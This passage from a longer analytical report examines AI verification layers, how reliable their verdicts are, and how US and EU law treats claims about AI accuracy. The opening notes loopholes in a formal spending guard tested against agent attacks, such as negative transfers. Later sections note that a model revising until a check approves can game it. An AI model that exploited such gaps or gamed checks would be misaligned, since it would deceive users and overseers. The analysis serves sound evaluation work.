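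Even with all of these assumptions, the theorem covers only rules that someone has written down. The formal version of the transfer example records the total sent, the limit and the agent's privilege level. It doesn't record who receives the money, so a transfer of 400 to a fraudster would satisfy every rule. Neither of its two rules forbids negative amounts, so unless the action format excludes them, a transfer of −300 would lower the running total and allow more payments before the limit is reached. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that the verifier proves the absence of violations of explicitly defined rules "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors".

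A second theorem, in an appendix, is that safety persists, but this follows from the definitions alone. The researchers define the system's possible transitions as those that satisfy the safety rules, and a state as safe if all possible transitions from it satisfy the rules. Every state is therefore safe, whatever the rules are. The theorem doesn't address the substantive question of whether the running software matches the definition.

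The guarantee can still be valuable. A company that wants its agent never to exceed a spending limit is much better off with a running total and a fixed rule than with a second model that judges each request. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of such judges ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the model.

The researchers report no successful attacks and no false positives for ePCA with five models. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. The test set contained 30 harmless payments and 60 attacks. By the arithmetic used earlier for spot checks, no errors in 30 cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the false positive rate, even for payments as simple as these. The attacks all tried to exceed the spending limit or to change the rules and privileges that protect it. The researchers counted only breaches of the rules they had given the solver as violations, so their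 test couldn't reveal a missing rule.

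## What does it mean when a layer marks an answer as verified?

A "verified" mark means that an answer was checked against something else, such as another answer, a document or a set of rules, and passed. How reliable the mark is depends on what the answer was checked against and how often the check is wrong, and users are rarely told either. The spending guard in the previous section could prove that a payment obeyed its rules, but not that the recipient was honest. Similarly, a layer that checks facts can show that an answer agrees with a source, but not that the source is correct.

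### What each method compares

| Method | What the layer compares the answer with | How a false answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Other answers from the same model to the same question | The model makes the same mistake each time |
| Second model as judge | What the judge learned in training, plus any documents it receives | The judge makes the same mistake, or is swayed by the style |
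| Groundedness check | The documents supplied with the question | The documents are wrong or out of date |
| Citation check | The cited source, or just its address | The source exists but doesn't support the claim |
| Confidence score | Often nothing outside the models involved | The score is too high for this kind of question |
| Translation into logic, then a solver | Written rules | The translation is wrong, or a rule is missing |

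Agreement among samples is good evidence against random errors but poor evidence against errors the model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times in ten. Three samples will then all give that answer 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. Such questions exist, and the KBF method for identifying models depends on them because it looks for answers that one model repeats, whether or not they are right.

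A second model can catch mistakes that the first one repeats, but it has weaknesses of its own. According to vLLM, a project that develops open-source software for running language models, models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers and answers in their own style, and they can reach different verdicts on the same input.

A groundedness check tests whether the supplied documents support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the lamp shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 without updating the document, the check would pass the false answer "You have 30 days" and fail the correct answer "You have 14 days."

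### What happens to 1,000 answers

Suppose a layer checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false. It flags 80% of the false answers and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers (30%) are false, so a flag is a reason to recheck an answer but doesn't show that it is wrong. The check reduces the risk of a false answer from 5% to 1.2%, which is useful, but 10 of the 865 answers that pass as "verified" are still false.

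The layer's verdict is right for 895 of the 1,000 answers, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A layer that marked every answer as verified would have an accuracy of 95%. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to describe a check when most answers are correct.

The 1.2% also depends on how many answers were false to begin with. If b is that share, β is the false negative rate and α is the false positive rate, then

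P(false | passed) = βb ÷ [βb + (1 − α)(1 − b)].

With b = 5%, β = 20% and α = 10%, this gives 1.2%. If customers start asking harder questions and b rises to 20%, it gives 5.3%, although the layer and its error rates haven't changed.

An operator with these figures could honestly write, "This answer passed an automatic check against our returns policy. In our tests on customers' questions, about 12 in 1,000 answers that passed were false." This tells readers what the answer was checked against, how often answers that pass are false, and which questions that rate applies to. "Verified" alone leaves all of this out, and most people would take it to mean that someone had established the answer was true.

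### HaluGate, step by step

HaluGate is vLLM's pipeline for catching answers that contradict the information the model was given. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres. The model then answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles this as follows:

1. A small classifier reads the question and decides whether it calls for facts. A request for a poem about autumn would skip the remaining steps.
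2. The pipeline collects the question, the tool's result and the model's answer.
3. A second small model reads all three and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. The pipeline keeps the "unsupported" labels above a confidence threshold, 0.8 by default, and joins neighbouring tokens. This produces two suspicious passages, "1950" and "500 meters".
4. A third model compares each passage with the tool's result. It decides whether the result contradicts the passage, supports it or leaves the matter open. If the result supports the passage, the pipeline drops the flag as a false alarm. Here it contradicts both.
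5. Depending on the operator's settings, the layer adds a warning to the response's technical headers, puts one in the text, blocks the answer or merely logs the problem.

All this adds between 76 and 162 milliseconds, according to vLLM, compared with several seconds for a large model acting as judge.

Everything after step 2 treats the tool's result as true. If the tool's database wrongly listed the tower's date as 1950, HaluGate would pass "1950" and flag the correct date.

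vLLM is frank about how weak the detector in step 3 is when used alone. Its F1 score is 59%. F1 combines precision P, the share of flags that are right, with recall R, the share of unsupported passages that the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

According to vLLM, the detector misses nearly half of the unsupported material, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The project's remedy is step 4, which can remove false alarms but can't recover anything step 3 missed, because it only examines passages that step 3 flagged. With the same detector and threshold, the full pipeline must also miss nearly half. vLLM gives no error rate for the whole pipeline, and its closing promise that HaluGate "will catch it before your users do" is hard to reconcile with the detector's miss rate.

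Step 1 adds another source of error. The classifier correctly classified 96.4% of the validation examples, but when it misclassifies a factual question as creative, the answer gets neither a check nor a warning.

HaluGate handles one case better than many products. If a question calls for facts but no tool has supplied any, it labels the answer as unverified instead of returning it without a label. But in vLLM's example, the label goes into the headers by default, so the application's developer has to pass it on to users.

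### Translating an answer into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a different kind of check, called Automated Reasoning. A customer uploads a policy document, such as the rules for approving mortgages. A language model turns the document into variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect, test and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver compares them with the rules.

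An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the solver reaches its verdict. Let M be the rules, P the facts in the question and C the conclusion in the answer. The three main results are:

- VALID if M ∧ P ⊨ C, so the conclusion must be true
- INVALID if M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C, so the conclusion must be false
- SATISFIABLE if neither holds, so the conclusion could be true or false

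Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means that the right side follows from the left. To test for VALID, the solver looks for a case in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion doesn't. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows, with no probability involved. This test is stricter than finding no contradiction, because an answer that is only compatible with the rules comes out as SATISFIABLE.

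The researchers' example shows why an exact method is attractive. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, but the discount is then only 25%, and a 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and the chatbot says no.

Without credits she would pay (22.50 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, so she is 35 cents short. Two Claude models acting as judges did this calculation and approved the answer. But with credits the fee is 28.125 + 10 = $38.125. She covers $15 of it with credits that cost her $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, her total is (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34, so she can get in. The solver found this case and returned SATISFIABLE.

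However, the result depends on the language model's interpretation of "the final expense" in the policy as what the visitor actually spends. If the park charges tax on the full fee of $38.125, she needs $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic would be correct under either reading, but it can't determine which one the park intended.

### Where the translation goes wrong

AWS tries to catch bad translations by having three language models translate each answer independently. By default, all three translations must have the same meaning before the solver's verdict counts. This check again relies on agreement among samples, and all three models can make the same misreading, particularly when the policy is unclear.

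An and colleagues found an ambiguity in Ryanair's refund policy. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Someone at the airline has to decide. In another case, under a general rule, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated got no refund, with exceptions listed later in the document. The automatic translation turned the general rule into one without exceptions, so when someone asked about being denied boarding, the rule and the exception contradicted each other. The check returned a fourth result, IMPOSSIBLE, which showed the researchers where to look.

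A wrong translation can leave the solver's verdict unchanged, as shown in work cited by *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls with a theorem prover. A customer who tests only whether verdicts are right can therefore miss an error that will affect a later question.

*Position* (2026) defends the overall approach, arguing that a result is certified when a sound solver makes the final check, whereas a learned judge can only make correctness probable. This is right about the final check, but the certificate covers the formula, and the customer wants to know whether the English sentence is correct. The translation between them may still be wrong, and the rules may have left something out.

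AWS acknowledges the second problem in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, which gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might return VALID if no variable records whether a note is fake. The layer also ignores any part of an answer that its variables don't cover, so a VALID answer may contain unchecked sentences. The layer only reports its findings, and the developer decides whether to block, revise or show the answer.

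### Where does "up to 99%" come from?

AWS released the product on 6 August 2025. In its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". The accompanying blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), repeated the figure. Neither described the test or the data behind it, or defined "accuracy".

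The research paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), followed on 12 November and reported "soundness" above 99%. Nine days later, AWS repeated the accuracy claim in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). AWS hasn't said that the two figures are the same, but soundness is the paper's only result for the product that resembles the advertised figure.

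The later version of the paper, by An and colleagues, defines soundness as

1 − (bad answers approved ÷ all decisions).

The researchers ran the check three times on each of 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, for 1,689 decisions. A third of the answers were bad, mostly because the researchers had removed a necessary condition or reversed the answer. The check approved a bad answer in ten of the 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

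A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. In 1,131 decisions on sound answers, this one approved 169, or 14.9%. Most people would understand "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean that the check approves 99 in 100 correct responses, not about 15. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or 5.6%.

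An and colleagues report all of these figures and acknowledge that a check can raise its soundness score by declining to approve answers. They argue that in banking or medicine a false approval does much more harm than a delay, and that an unapproved answer can go to a person or back to the model for revision. That is a sensible design for a guard, but it isn't what the advertisement describes.

The paper also compares the product with most of the other methods in this section. Amazon ran the test on data it hasn't published, so the comparison deserves some caution, but it covers several methods on the same questions:

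| Method | Sound answers approved | Bad answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agreeing | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Judge model, three verdicts agreeing | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| One judge model with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Repeated samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 86.3% | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| Groundedness check on the whole answer (FACTS Grounding) | 87.6% | 49.1% | 21.7% |

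The logical method approved the fewest bad answers of these five. But a user who sees a mark of approval mainly cares about the last column. There, a single judge model came close to the logical method while approving nearly four times as many sound answers. The gap between 5.6% and 7.3% could easily be chance, since there were only ten wrong approvals.

These percentages would look better in ordinary use, where far fewer than a third of answers are bad. If the product's rates held for the earlier 1,000 answers, it would approve 142 sound answers and about one false one. Fewer than 1% of its approvals would be wrong, so the mark would be quite informative when it appeared. The product would withhold approval from the other 857 answers, 808 of them sound. About 5.7% of those 857 would be false, compared with 5% of all 1,000, so users would learn almost nothing from a missing mark.

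The main test used rules that nobody had corrected by hand. When people spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's policy, the share of sound answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and soundness reached 100%, meaning the layer approved none of the 18 bad answers. With a sample that small, the arithmetic used for spot checks shows that the true share of bad answers approved could still be as high as 15%. The people correcting the rules also had access to about two thirds of the test cases.

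Revision also helped on policies from six businesses, where three rounds of feedback raised the share of answers marked VALID from 9% to 46%. But a model that keeps revising until a check approves may find an answer that merely satisfies the check. In a separate test, 14 questions had no answer in the source document. After up to ten revisions, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one of them, a three-verdict judge approved answers to nine, and the other three methods approved answers to all 14.

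### What would a truth score of 87 mean?

Some layers return a number instead of a mark. *Independent Verification Layer for LLM Output (Beyond Retrieval & Guardrails)*, a LangChain forum post by the developer dosamani, presents TruCite, which gives each answer a "Truth Score" from 0 to 100 and then allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. The score draws on the answer's structure, its signs of uncertainty and whether its figures have supporting evidence. These are reasonable things to check, but dosamani doesn't say what should be true of an answer that scores 87.

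A score is calibrated if it matches how often some event happens. For an event E and a score s between 0 and 1,

P(E | score = s) = s.

If E is "every statement in the answer is true", then about 87 of every 100 answers that score 0.87 should contain no false statement. To test this, someone collects answers with similar scores, has experts judge them without seeing the scores, and compares the average score with the share that are right. If only 70 of 100 answers scoring about 0.87 are right, the score is much too high. The margin of error with 100 answers is about 7 points, so a serious test needs more answers.

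The vendor has to state which event the score measures because different events give very different numbers. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 98.6% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.986¹⁰ ≈ 87%. The same answer could correctly get a score of 99 for a typical claim and 87 for the whole answer.

The test population matters just as much. Suppose that a score of 87 is calibrated on a set of questions where half the answers are true. The odds that such an answer is true are 0.87 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 6.7, and as the starting odds were even, the score has multiplied them by 6.7. If the score carries the same weight elsewhere, then:

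| Share of all answers that are true | Chance that an answer scoring 87 is true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 20% | 63% |

A company that tunes its score on general trivia and sells it to hospitals can be badly wrong without having changed anything.

Even if a score is calibrated, a buyer also needs to know how well it separates true answers from false ones, for example from the two error rates at the threshold the product uses. If 95% of answers are true, a layer that gives every answer a score of 95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone find the 5% that are false.

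NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* shows how hard a score is to interpret without this information. The article describes a shop's AI assistant with a layer that blocks answers whose "trustworthiness" is below 0.7. The assistant told one customer that nose rings can't be returned, although the policy mentioned only earrings. That answer scored 0.58, and the layer rightly blocked it. The assistant told another customer, "I can't provide a phone number or direct contact information". Nothing in that answer was made up, but it scored 0.45, lower than the nose-ring answer.

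The answer that passed, with a score of 0.92, said that a disappointed customer may be able to get a refund if the item is unused and unworn. It left out the policy's 30-day limit and its requirement for original packaging. NVIDIA credits the answer with "strict adherence to the policy document". Each of the three scores makes sense if "trustworthy" means something slightly different each time. Nobody can show that any of them is wrong without a stated event that the scores refer to.

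### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Legal research was an early public test of such promises. By 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers, were selling assistants that retrieve cases and statutes before a model answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

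In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these products at Stanford with 202 legal questions that they had publicly registered beforehand. They checked the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and answers that gave no source as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
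|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

Each figure is based on about 200 questions, so it has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

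The assistants usually cited real cases. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's assistant sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had held. A check that only confirmed the cited case existed would have passed these answers, and LexisNexis's promise about linked citations was arguably true in that narrow sense. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and read the source to discover them.

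A check on citations can make errors harder to find. Westlaw's assistant repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has marked as no longer good law. If so, the layer left the outdated rule in the answer but omitted the citation that could have alerted readers to the error.

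Both companies disputed the results. LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, as Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on hundreds of real customer questions, with two lawyers grading each answer. It thought the Stanford researchers had included types of question that it rarely or never sees. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares the 90% with Stanford's 42%.

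Different questions can produce different rates, so both figures could be right, but the explanation fits the Stanford results poorly. Accuracy was highest on the oddest questions, which had a false premise, and lower on the ordinary research questions that lawyers are likely to ask. Part of the gap may come from grading, since the Stanford team counted a correct answer with an unsuitable citation as a hallucination. Legal answers are also difficult to grade. When a fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers in the Stanford study, the labels agreed 85.4% of the time.

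Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten would be inaccurate, which is far from "nearly zero". Thomson Reuters noted that the product's home page had always warned of occasional inaccuracies. Two months later, Westlaw's head of product management proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "errors", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications (Dahn, 2024, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*). This is good advice, and following it would have ruled out the slogan "hallucination-free".

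A newer evaluation, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), found higher accuracy. It put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The specialist products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the specialist products scored six points higher on average. The products' overall scores ranged from 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers working without AI.

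These results don't show progress since the Stanford study, because the products, questions and grading were all different. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and all the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The products that took part still gave a substantial share of inaccurate answers, and a general chatbot was as accurate as tools built around legal databases.

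### How people read marks, doubts and citations

A mark can also change how people judge answers that don't carry it. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with news headlines. In the first experiment, with 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines a little less. The warnings also made people rate the false headlines without a warning as more accurate than a control group did.

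A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those and rose to 36.2% for the false ones without a warning. That increase disappeared when some true headlines were also marked as verified, probably because people could then see that an unmarked headline hadn't been checked.

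The participants' reasoning was sensible. In the 1,000-answer example, an answer without a flag has a 1.2% risk of being false, compared with 5% for answers overall. The inference fails when the layer never checked the answer. The size of the effect may not carry over from social media headlines to a chatbot's answers, but the same ambiguity arises whenever a layer shows only warnings.

Expressing doubt in words can make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still relied on some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.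 The benefit in practice would depend on the layer expressing doubt where the answer is likely to be wrong, since doubt attached to every answer wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Citations, by contrast, seem to raise people's trust in an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This is a problem for a legal assistant that links to real but irrelevant cases, because the links would raise trust most among people who don't open them.

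## What does the law require, and what should an honest description say?

US law requires a company to have evidence for an objective claim about a product before it makes the claim. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply models and the systems built on them. Neither gives users a general right to know that a layer rewrote their prompt or that a different model answered. A vendor who wants customers to understand a layer therefore has to tell them more than these laws require.

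### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) explains that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. For example, "catches 95% of false answers" is an objective claim that needs evidence, while "a joy to use" is too vague to need any.

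How much evidence a company needs depends partly on its advertisement. If the advertisement says "tests prove" a claim, the company must have tests that prove it. If the advertisement doesn't mention evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field think is reasonable. Claims about a layer that summarizes hospital records therefore need much better evidence than claims about one that suggests titles for holiday photographs. The company also needs evidence for anything customers would reasonably take the claim to imply, so it can't defend "verified" with a narrow sense of the word that few customers would have in mind.

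The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* adds that misrepresenting the level or type of evidence is unlawful in itself. Claims about safety features need scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using accepted methods. The cases behind that rule concern products such as brake devices and pomegranate juice, but a vendor who advertises a guard layer as a safety feature would be unwise to assume the rule doesn't apply.

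A vendor must also have evidence for a claim before making it, and the FTC doesn't accept later evidence as a substitute. Suppose a vendor advertises a 95% detection rate in March without having tested the layer, and a test in June gives 96%. The vendor broke the rule in March even though the claim was true. The FTC may consider the June result when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

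### Workado and the 98.3% detector

Workado sold a tool for estimating whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company hadn't built or trained the model inside the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts, half by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text, including text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, and told customers that it was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

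The claim was therefore about the wrapped system on one kind of text, but the evidence came from testing the upstream model on another kind. Workado had run no tests of its own. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

An FTC official said in the FTC announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is also inaccurate as a description of the whole product. The 53.2% covers only AI-written texts, so it corresponds to a false negative rate of 46.8%. If both figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of AI and human texts, the model must have recognized

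2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

of the human texts, where a coin would have managed 50%. A student worried about a false accusation and an editor trying to catch AI-written articles would care about different figures, and neither would learn much from "98.3%" or "a coin toss".

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3-0. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must post a description of its evidence on its product web pages no later than a day after making such a claim. The order requires no payment and generally lasts 20 years.

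### DoNotPay and the robot lawyer

DoNotPay advertised a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer", able to draft "ironclad" letters and help customers sue. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, describes a wrapped system made up of a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. None of these parts had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of US laws and court decisions.

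DoNotPay hadn't tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and it hadn't hired lawyers to check the features' quality. In one example, a customer who wanted to sue for assault could describe the incident only in a short phrase. Anything the customer added at the end got the same irrelevant reply about account settings, and the service then produced a half-page letter. The company also claimed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address, a claim the FTC called simply false.

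The FTC's final order, approved five to none, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. In letters to commenters, the FTC explained that DoNotPay couldn't advertise any internet-enabled product as performing a professional service, legal or otherwise, like a human unless it had evidence. A good upstream model wouldn't have been enough to support the claims, because the advertising described the whole service.

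### Pieces and one hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) says the investigation "found" deceptive claims, but it also makes the much weaker claim that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals.

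Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the press release misrepresented a voluntary agreement. Pieces also says there was no financial penalty. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the advertised rate was wrong.

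Supporting that rate would have taken a lot of evidence, though. By the arithmetic used for spot checks, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. At two minutes per output, that would take a clinician 10,000 hours. A buyer would also need to know whether the rate is per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 50 statements and one statement in 100,000 is severely wrong, about one summary in 2,000 contains a severe error. A company can also lower the rate by defining "severe" more narrowly, without improving the product.

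### What changed in 2025 and 2026

These cases continued after the change of government in 2025. Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the FTC since then, had voted for the DoNotPay complaint and called it "a great example" of enforcement against companies that deceive people about generative AI. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has curtailed "enforcement related to the actual capabilities of AI products" but still pursues false statements about what the products can do.

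In the one clear reversal, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, on 22 December 2025, according to the trade site Everything-PR (2026). The agency still resolved two more AI cases, Growth Cave and Air AI, in January and March 2026. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) treats Growth Cave as a sign that the agency is still applying the same law to deceptive AI claims. According to Everything-PR, the largest judgments in this group of cases involved promises about earnings, so Workado remains the closer precedent for a middleware vendor.

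Businesses that buy layers also have some protection. A 2026 case against the advertising company CMG concerned AI claims to business customers. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the proposed orders would forbid misrepresentations about the features of CMG's services, its use of voice data and its geographic targeting.

The advertising industry also runs its own review body, the National Advertising Division. A separate Holland & Knight article (2026) lists the division's recurring complaints about AI advertising, including promotion of unreleased features, demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and a lack of objective evidence. The division's decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and opposing lawyers can cite them.

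On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that could affect hidden layers directly. It covers AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. Consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate and useful answers, partly because companies advertise them that way, so a company that deliberately pursues another aim without disclosing it may be deceiving them. The FTC generally treats hallucinations differently, because they result from the limits of the technology.

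The main examples in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concern ideology, political pressure and changes made to comply with state laws, but the reasoning could extend to a safeguard that secretly weakens answers. According to the statement, a company could avoid deception by making "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model". The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so the original disclosure about Claude Fable 5, a paragraph deep in a 319-page document, might not have been enough.

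The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement is a proposal, and parts of it are contested. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers have given it objectives materially different from what users expect. But he argues that other parts of the statement depart significantly from how the agency has analysed such questions before.

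### What the EU AI Act asks of a company that builds on another's model

The AI Act distinguishes between general-purpose models, such as large language models, and AI systems built with them. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work. If the lamp shop has an assistant built and offers it to customers under the shop's name, the shop is probably the system's provider, even though another company is the model's provider.

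Article 50 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people using it know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It would entitle Maria Keller to know that no person was typing the replies.

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits, and to keep that documentation up to date. Providers of free, open-source models are largely exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act doesn't require the company that builds an assistant to pass all of this documentation on to its customers.

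A company that changes someone else's system can take over the provider's duties. This matters most for high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

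A recruitment firm that adds a prompt and a scoring layer to a general chatbot so that it ranks applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the firm doesn't change the model's weights. The provider and the suppliers of the system's components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

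A company can also become the provider of a modified model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁴. A small fine-tuning correction would fall far below it, and a layer that only adds instructions or filters answers involves no training. A layer's operator can therefore greatly change what users see without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

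### Changes that neither law requires anyone to announce

The AI Act's transparency rule doesn't require the lamp shop to tell Maria Keller that its router chose a small model, or that other layers added a policy sentence and deleted a promise. The FTC Act also imposes no general duty to announce each change.

US law could still apply if the router made the shop's advertising false, as it would if the shop claimed that its large model answered every question. An omission can also be deceptive if it leaves customers with a false impression about something that matters to them. But a shop that offers "an AI assistant" has promised very little, and a customer would find it hard to show that a change of model deceived her. Vague advertising is legally safer than a specific claim, which is unfortunate because the specific claim tells customers more.

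Contracts can fill some of the gap. A business customer can require an operator to give notice before changing the upstream model and to include a field in every response that records any fallback. Someone using a free chatbot has no such bargaining power and depends on what the operator chooses to show. Privacy law may add duties about the personal data that a layer stores.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

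Vendors often answer questions about trust with a certificate or an audit report. The most common in the US software industry is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company can add any of four other areas: availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

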